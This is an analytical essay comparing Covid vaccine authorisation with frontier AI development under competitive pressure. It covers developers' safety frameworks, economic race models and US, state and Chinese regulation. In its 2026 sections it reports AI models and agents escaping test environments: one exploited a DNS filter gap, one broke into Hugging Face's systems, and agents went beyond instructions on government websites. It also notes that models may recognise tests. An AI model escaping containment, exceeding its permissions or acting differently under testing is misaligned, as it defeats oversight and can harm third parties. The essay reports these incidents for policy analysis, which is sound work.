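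Russia also had a serious epidemic, so the disease might explain the early registration. But Russia began large-scale vaccination only in December, partly because it had few doses. Registering the vaccine in August made Russia the first country to register one, but provided very little protection. In February 2021 the developers reported that the vaccine was 91.6% effective, based on nearly 20,000 people in the large trial. Outside scientists complained of discrepancies in the figures and could not get the underlying data. Even if the vaccine was that effective, Russian officials could not have known it in August.

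The American response doesn't fit the idea that one country's haste makes its rival rush too. The US health secretary, Alex Azar, said the point was not to be first, and less than two months later the FDA published a rule for vaccines that was stricter than the emergency law required.

### A two-month wait during an election campaign

The FDA wanted vaccine makers to follow at least half of the people in their trials for two months or more after the last dose. Krause and Gruber explain that side effects of vaccines generally start within six weeks, so two months leaves time to notice and investigate them. The wait also helped show whether protection lasted, because some early antibodies peak within two to four weeks. Krause and Gruber accepted that there was a case for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used new technology. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of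 data on effectiveness.

The guidance also called for at least five severe Covid-19 cases in the placebo group, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Without such cases, a trial could show that a vaccine prevented coughs and fevers but not that it kept people out of hospital.

These requirements made it very unlikely that the FDA could authorise a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis found that the White House held up the guidance containing them for weeks because it would affect the timetable. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month requirement without asking for permission, in an appendix to a briefing paper for its outside advisers. The White House approved the formal guidance the same day. The Democrats who led the investigation had an obvious political interest in faulting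 a Republican president, but they based much of their account on emails and on testimony from Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

The rule seems to have caused only a short delay, of at most 11 days in Pfizer's case. The company announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had the safety data.

Foreign competition played a small part at the end. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, and Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, summoned Hahn the same day. In a phone call on 11 December, Meadows made a remark that Hahn thought might be about his job, and the FDA authorised the vaccine that day. But Hahn had told Meadows the previous evening that the agency would go ahead, so the remark probably sped up the authorisation by only hours. Both countries relied on Pfizer's large trial but differed in how fast they reviewed the evidence.

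### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

A new vaccine often takes about ten years to develop, and much of that time is spent waiting. A company first tests the vaccine on a few dozen people to find a dose and spot obvious side effects (phase 1), then on hundreds (phase 2), then on thousands or tens of thousands (phase 3). It usually analyses the results of each phase and raises money for the next before starting it. It sets up large-scale production late, because most candidates fail and a factory for a failed vaccine is worthless.

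Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, removed much of this waiting. Moderna gave the first volunteer its vaccine in March and began a phase 3 trial of 30,000 people in July, while still following people from the earlier phases. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Pfizer paid for its own development but had a $1.95 billion US order that depended on authorisation.

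Most of the added risk was financial. If a vaccine failed, the government would throw away the doses, and nobody outside the trials would have taken them. The government backed six vaccines, and the FDA had authorised only three of them by the spring of 2021. Starting phase 3 early did put more volunteers at risk, because a problem that appeared late in phase 1 would by then have affected thousands of people. But those volunteers had consented, and doctors were watching them closely.

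The overlap did not make the phase 3 trials smaller. In Pfizer's trial, about 22,000 people received the vaccine. A group that size has only about a 20% chance of including even one case of a side effect as rare as the one in 1976, but the chance would have been the same in an ordinary trial of that size. Regulators found the rarest harms later. In April 2021 they paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of an unusual blood clot among nearly seven million doses. They also found that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

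Some safety evidence was lost, mainly because of the early authorisation rather than the overlap. The FDA had two months of follow-up when it would normally want six. Krause and Gruber had also warned against vaccinating everyone in the placebo groups after authorisation, because researchers would then have nobody to compare the vaccinated people with. Companies began offering those volunteers the vaccine within weeks of authorisation. Refusing them during a deadly winter would have been hard, but vaccinating them ended the best comparison of long-term effects.

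### What protected the standard

Hydroxychloroquine, plasma and the vaccines were all authorized under the same emergency law. Its "may be effective" test is vague enough that officials under pressure can persuade themselves that weak evidence meets it. The vaccine guidance was more specific, asking for two months of follow-up data. Hahn told the House panel that he resisted changes to this guidance partly because the press would report them and public confidence would fall further.

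Pfizer had also fixed in advance how it would judge its trial. Its published plan allowed an independent committee to look at the results after 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases of Covid-19, with a final analysis at 164, according to BioPharma Dive. A company that could look at any time, and stop when the results were good, would be more likely to mistake luck for a working vaccine. Pfizer made the plan more cautious by dropping the look at 32 cases after talks with the FDA, and its first results covered 94 cases.

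The FDA was not fully independent, since the health secretary was above it and the president could dismiss its head, but it had career scientists, outside advisers who met in public, and the legal power to refuse authorisation. Its vaccine guidance applied to every company, so none could reach the American market sooner by monitoring its trial volunteers for less time. The companies wanted strict standards too. In September 2020, nine vaccine makers publicly promised not to seek authorisation before they had evidence from large trials. They had other products to sell, and a dangerous vaccine would have damaged all of them.

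### How far the comparison works for AI

AI developers and drug companies both do most of their own safety testing. Pfizer ran its own trial, but it then had to give its data to the FDA and wait for permission. An American AI developer usually decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to release, though members of Congress have proposed a regulator.

Such a regulator would need something to measure. Vaccine researchers count how many people fall ill in each trial group. AI developers can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request, but they have not agreed on how often is too often. There are no cases to count of the worst outcomes, such as a model escaping human control and causing a catastrophe. A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises the test, a problem that vaccine researchers don't have. The FDA chose its two-month waiting period based on long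 experience of when side effects appear. A rule for AI could easily include a fixed waiting period too, but nobody has comparable experience with new AI models on which to base its length.

Monitoring after release would help with AI harms that are small and frequent, such as bad medical advice. Officials in 1976 could stop the vaccinations as soon as they saw a pattern, and the harm stopped growing. Monitoring is much less useful if the first serious failure is a disaster, or if the developer has published the model for anyone to download and can't withdraw it.

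The emergency argument is also weaker for AI. A virus keeps spreading while a regulator waits, but much of the danger from advanced AI comes from its developers, who would reduce it by waiting together. But if criminals are already using AI to break into hospitals' computers, for example, delaying a model that could find and fix the weaknesses does real harm, which a regulator could weigh as the FDA does. The possibility that China might release a model first is a comparable reason to hurry only if a Chinese lead would itself cause harm.

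AI developers could copy the overlapping steps most easily. They can write tests before a model is finished, try them on partly trained versions and book computing power for outside testers in advance. This would shorten the time to release without shortening the tests. But unlike an unapproved vaccine dose in a warehouse, a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI found in 2026 when an unreleased model escaped its test environment. A developer that overlaps training with testing therefore needs to be willing to stop training when a test goes badly, even if it has already paid for the rest of the run.

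## Do AI companies relax safety rules because of rivals, and which rivals?

The FDA's waiting period bound every vaccine maker, but frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic both state in theirs what they may do if a competitor takes less care. Companies rarely say in advance how rivalry could change their safety effort.

### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

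*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, April 2025) added that the company may adjust its safety requirements if "another frontier AI developer" releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These requirements depend on which of two levels a model's dangerous capabilities reach. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing one. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development.

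OpenAI attached conditions to the adjustment. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Staying ahead of a rival's safeguards is a weak condition if the rival has hardly any. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but how strict it is depends on the danger. If a competitor has already released a model that helps anyone design a biological weapon, criminals whom OpenAI turned away could use that model, so a similar model from OpenAI might add little risk. The same reasoning fails for a model that acts against its instructions. OpenAI's model could escape and do damage whatever the competitor's model does, so the competitor's carelessness gives OpenAI no safety reason to relax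 its own safeguards.

### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

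Anthropic gave up that commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not yet happened, so it was preparing for a careless competitor rather than reacting to a particular one.

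In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks that stopping the most capable state hackers isn't currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" in which policymakers had come to put competitiveness and economic growth first. American politicians often cite China to justify that priority, so interstate tension may have contributed indirectly, but the post doesn't mention China.

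An appendix to the new policy replaced the general promise with three narrower ones.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

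In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a careless competitor, the case that most worries people who write about AI races. Its two promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model before it can conclude that it leads. A well-hidden project in California or China could leave that in doubt, so secrecy between rivals would weaken the promise even if Anthropic were far ahead.

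The three promises are unchanged in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, though the text around them has changed slightly. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. In version 3.4, it also states that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which expresses an intent but leaves the decision to the company.

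Version 3.0 also lets Anthropic defend a decision to proceed partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk that other developers create anyway. This argument can mislead when several companies use it. Suppose three developers each run an independent 10% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 27%, and it would still be 19% if one developer stopped. Each could truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it, and all three would continue. As checks on this argument, the policy requires Anthropic to describe how its safeguards compare with competitors'. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, both Anthropic's board and an independent trust that helps govern the company must approve the risk report.

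A weaker promise doesn't necessarily mean less safety effort. The same rewrite committed Anthropic to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to outside review of some of those reports. But it also made it possible for Anthropic to cut corners under competitive pressure without breaking its own rules.

### Do the frameworks single out China?

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's appendix refers to a competitor's nationality. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations across the field adopted comparable ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta instead asked whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. A competitor's release could therefore make Meta's own model count as less dangerous, because Meta's would no longer be unique. Meta came closest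 to invoking national rivalry when it introduced the framework by arguing that open models are essential to American leadership and national security.

Anthropic's policy mentions foreign states as possible thieves. For the most capable models, the company recommends security that could stop even attackers backed by leading states. It adds that developers who belong to a credible common safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats. Hostility between states therefore raises the level of security Anthropic thinks developers need, and an international agreement could make safety easier to achieve.

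The clause doesn't mention China, but that is only weak evidence that China didn't matter. The phrase "another frontier AI developer" covers DeepSeek as well as Google, and a company that sells around the world has good reasons not to name a country. OpenAI published the clause less than three months after DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. But between those dates xAI released Grok 3 without a detailed safety report, so an American competitor could just as easily have prompted the clause.

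### Hurried tests and rivals' releases

The few reported cases of companies hurrying releases by shortening their tests mostly follow American advances. If fear of China leads companies to shorten tests, these releases should tend to follow Chinese advances instead.

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The company acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied cutting corners.

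OpenAI released o3, the model that testers reportedly had only days to examine, on 16 April 2025. Meta had released Llama 4 eleven days earlier, Google Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks earlier, and DeepSeek R1 almost three months earlier. All three releases could have added to the pressure, but the American ones were more recent.

OpenAI responded directly to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A week after R1's release, Sam Altman welcomed DeepSeek as a commercial rival, saying it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, but Altman had said in December that it would arrive around the end of January, so R1 can't have hastened it by much. Altman reacted more strongly to Google's Gemini 3 in December 2025, declaring a "code red" inside the company, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than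 two weeks later. A company can also launch faster by dropping features or moving staff from other projects, so a faster launch doesn't prove that it shortened testing.

Former employees have complained mainly about products. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former employee, invoked China to ask for more protection, saying he had warned OpenAI's board that its security was too weak to stop foreign spies. People who leave a company may be bitter or know only part of what happened, and employees who are satisfied with the safety testing have little reason to speak up. Their testimony is still useful here because a former employee who wanted to criticise OpenAI could have blamed an arms race with China and found plenty of listeners.

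### Why OpenAI paused in 2026

OpenAI halted work on its most advanced models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, then held back a model that was nearly ready for release. It faced fierce competition from rivals at home and abroad throughout, so these decisions show that other concerns can outweigh competitive pressure.

OpenAI said it made the first pause because an unreleased model had escaped and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the pause was in line with OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI was also about to revise the framework, which it had described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It began to prepare a new version in August,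 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September an AI agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its test environment. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the company abandoned the training run. OpenAI was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

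On 28 September OpenAI announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss safety, so it was also good publicity.

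Better relations with China don't explain these decisions. Relations had not improved before the first pause. Trump and Xi met in the week of the second and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. But OpenAI attributed that pause to an escape that had happened on 20 September, and Trump soon told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". OpenAI gave no sign that it paused because it felt safely ahead, although a company that believed Trump might have done so. Two escapes in three months are a simpler explanation.

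Other circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to pause. The September pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service that other companies pay to use, so OpenAI kept its current income. It was also short of computing power, and computers that aren't training a new model can serve customers instead. Siddiqui notes that in early September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because existing customers were using Astra so heavily. Meanwhile, its closest competitor, Anthropic, had found three escapes when it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

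The pauses were also short. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the second one from 20 September to 1 October, and the company released a successor to the delayed model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Like the Moon programmes after Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1, OpenAI slowed down after visible accidents while its rivalries continued.

OpenAI seems to worry about its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company said that the pauses were a competitive disadvantage and that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane cited "American leadership", without naming China, as a reason for safeguards, arguing that people won't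 adopt technology they don't trust.

### What models of competing firms add

Two recent economic models examine how competition between companies affects safety when no foreign government is involved.

Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI with broadly human abilities. In their main result, summarised in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to cause harm.

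Firms in this model may keep racing even when they expect the race to leave them worse off than if nobody had started it. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a firm 100, and its rival's work carries a 20% risk of one. If the firm stays out, it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the risk rises to 25%, but the firm has an even chance of winning a prize worth 20 if all goes well. Its expected payoff is then

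$$-0.25 \times 100 + 0.75 \times 0.5 \times 20 = -17.5$$

The firm joins because it would lose 17.5 by joining and 20 by staying out. This could explain how company leaders can sincerely warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why some ask for regulation that would bind their own firm. It also means that limiting firms' resources can backfire, because when there are only a few competitors, extra resources may let each spend more on safety.

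The economist Li Gan quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs each reserve 5% of their computing power for safety and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The race begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

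Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay at every lab reduces the accumulated danger. If a common rule binds all the labs, they should accept the delay whenever V is at least r, the monthly cost of receiving their profits later. A lab that decides alone faces a worse bargain. If only one of N labs waits, the danger falls by just V/N. The lab still pays r, and it also loses some of its chance at the prize, which costs it κπ(N − 1)/N. Here π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The lab is indifferent when V/N equals the sum of those two costs, and multiplying by N gives

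$$V = Nr + \kappa\pi(N-1)$$

In the paper's example, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. Under a common rule, a month's delay is acceptable if it cuts the danger by 0.25%. A racing lab requires a cut of about 8.3%, of which 7.5 percentage points are due to the contest for the prize.

| Illustrative case | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 28 months | 53% |
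| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |

These figures illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. The 18 months that three labs take to finish and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at that speed. The 69 months follow from the model, but only if the labs cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power, which is close to stopping. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, though the commercial prize then explains less than half of the difference on average.

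The two models disagree somewhat about whether one company can improve matters alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. When one lab in Gan's example almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This lowers the risk from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule achieves. Events in 2026 can't settle the disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training, but each had its own escaped agents to deal with, so neither was necessarily responding to the other.

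More safety work helps less than one might hope if labs remain free to race. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the labs speed up, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. By the same logic, the White House Accord of September 2026 would leave the incentive to race in place, because the six companies agreed to safety audits but not to any limit on speed.

### How much of the pressure comes from abroad?

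Gan leaves foreign competitors out of the model, yet the labs still race hard. The table gives a rough idea of how much risk one foreign competitor might add. Suppose three of the four racing labs are American and the fourth is Chinese, equally capable and interested only in the same commercial prize. If the Chinese lab disappeared, the risk would fall from 81% to 75%. If a common rule then bound the three American labs, it would fall to 6%. Hostility between the two countries could make the foreign lab matter more, since a government might fear a Chinese victory far more than Google fears OpenAI's. But Chinese developers are some months behind the American frontier, which should make them matter less.

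The companies' record is consistent with the model. Reports of hurried testing and early launches match American competitors' releases more closely than Chinese ones, former staff complain about products, and the competitor clauses don't depend on where a rival is based. China's clearest direct effect was through DeepSeek, which worried OpenAI as a commercial rival. So most of the pressure on American companies' testing schedules is probably commercial, and most of that comes from domestic rivals. However, the evidence comes largely from OpenAI, and companies don't publish records of the meetings in which they set launch dates.

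Foreign rivalry has more influence on whether anyone can impose a common rule. Competition law is one reason companies can't easily agree among themselves to slow down, so a limit would probably have to come from a government. Lawmakers who fear China may refuse to pass a limit that binds only American companies.

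## Has US-China rivalry changed what governments require of AI developers?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies that trained the largest AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. Three days later, in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

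Rivalry with China may have weakened the rules for AI developers. Alternatively, officials may have wanted weaker rules anyway and found China a useful argument. Rivalry may also strengthen the rules in the long run, because governments that fear each other start to treat AI as a security matter. Each of these could be true of some decisions but not others.

Trump would probably have revoked Biden's order even without the rivalry with China. He didn't name China in the January order, and Biden's government, which had imposed the reporting rule, also regarded China as a rival. In July 2024, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Biden's order, complaining that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek's R1 came out on the day of the revocation, too late to have caused it.

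The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* argues that American companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" for the country to keep its lead. The part about removing regulation doesn't mention China, though the plan does elsewhere, such as when it calls for checking Chinese models for censorship and countering Chinese influence in international bodies that propose AI rules. The plan also tells agencies to look for AI rules to repeal under an earlier order on deregulation in general. The administration was cutting rules even in industries that weren't competing with China, so it would probably have cut some AI rules without the rivalry.

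AI companies had asked for some of this. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House that state AI laws risked "undermining America's leadership position", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). In the same submission, it argued that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws. Google asked the government to override a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reported. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar argument in August 2026, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

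### Twelve days in 2026

Trump cited China most directly when he refused to sign an order on testing AI models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them. The White House then drafted an order under which developers could let the government examine such models early. Trump invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May, but cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand.

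Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he signed a new version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Developers can decline to take part. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence, although some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy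 Press.

Accounts of the cancellation differ on how much China mattered. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement, slow American developers and let China take the lead. But a source told Axios the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation.

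This is one of the few dated comparisons in the American record, and it is better evidence of the effect of lobbying than of rivalry. The review period fell by two thirds in twelve days, during which nobody reported a change in China's AI programme or in relations with Beijing. The callers may still have persuaded Trump by citing China. If so, the rivalry mattered because it gave them an argument that a president who disliked regulation was ready to believe.

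The loss to safety was probably modest. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order but accepted that a 90-day window had real drawbacks, because a developer that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, might also have struggled to keep up, since developers had recently released six models in three months. CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers, and those didn't depend on the order.

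### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz, who championed the ban in the Senate, argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without copying European regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

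On 11 December 2025, Trump issued the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and wrote, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He told the Justice Department to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

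This is the clearest official statement that rivalry is a reason to override AI rules, though it refers to adversaries without naming China. But Trump's specific complaints were that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws interfere with trade between states. None of these complaints depends on rivalry with China. His one example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against that law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

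Three large states now have laws for frontier AI developers, and an executive order can't repeal them. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | What large developers must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
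| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar requirements, and pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

These duties depend on a developer's size and on what its models do, regardless of what China does. American developers therefore face more binding safety rules at the end of 2026 than they did under Biden, despite two years of federal hostility to such rules.

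States can pass more rules and still end up with weaker ones than they would have passed without the pressure. New York's legislature originally voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, and for a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in December 2025, days after Trump's order, but only if the maximum fine for a first violation was cut to $1 million and the ban was removed. Hochul also wanted New York's law to resemble California's, and technology companies had lobbied hard, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to fear of China.

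In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that opponents had warned would help China. His stated objection was that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill.

### Promises without penalties

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the controls that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia accepted. Each developer should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure the models don't break into other computers. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check those controls, and independent board members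 should oversee both.

The accord's promise about break-ins followed incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models had reached beyond their test environments. These accidents are a more obvious cause of the accord than anything China did. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

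The accord had no timetable until December. The companies have now agreed to form their safety teams, hire an auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a developer could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that the accord has no penalties either. A company that breaks its commitments risks only embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law, though the audits could still lower risk by making developers take more care.

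Members of Congress have proposed stricter requirements for AI developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would impose the strictest pre-release rule by requiring developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

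None of these is law, and all of them would leave stronger state laws in place. As Transformer describes them, their main powers depend on how dangerous a model is, not on who else is building one. China is more likely to come up in the debate over whether to pass them, because Sacks reportedly warned Trump about compulsory approval in one country. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, was less strict, since the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model.

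### What China requires

China, facing the same rivalry, regulated AI services earlier than the United States did. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register the model's algorithm with the authorities. Under a technical standard, companies are to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.

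Most of the risks in the standard concern what a model says, including political content that the Communist Party forbids. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. If an unreleased Chinese model escaped from its test environment, as OpenAI's did, these rules would not have required anyone to test it beforehand. The rules therefore show that China's government is willing to make companies test models before release, but they reveal less about whether it would slow down frontier research.

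Chinese regulators softened their 2023 AI rules before they took effect. The April draft required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, but the July version only required them to take effective steps to improve it. Singer and Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), argue that Chinese leaders loosen control of AI when they feel technologically behind or the economy is weak, and tighten it when they feel confident. In 2023 the economy was weak and ChatGPT had just exposed China's lag. If Singer and Sheehan are right, rivalry weakens Chinese rules mainly when China's leaders think they are behind. However, the government left a general AI law off its 2025 legislative plan, even though DeepSeek's success should by then have made it more confident.

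The Chinese government has since changed direction again. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said it would speed up work on AI legislation and on safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover development and testing inside a company, which the 2023 rules mostly exclude. Their effect will depend largely on whether they are compulsory and how they treat the most capable models.

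That month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The article warned that frontier models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

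The essay is evidence against the common American argument that Beijing would treat any American caution as a chance to get ahead, though it doesn't oblige developers to do anything and the Party may have meant it partly for foreign readers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that China has its own debate about whether it can prioritize safety without losing to America. Advocates of caution in each country would have an easier job if the other country took safety seriously.

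### Europe and Britain

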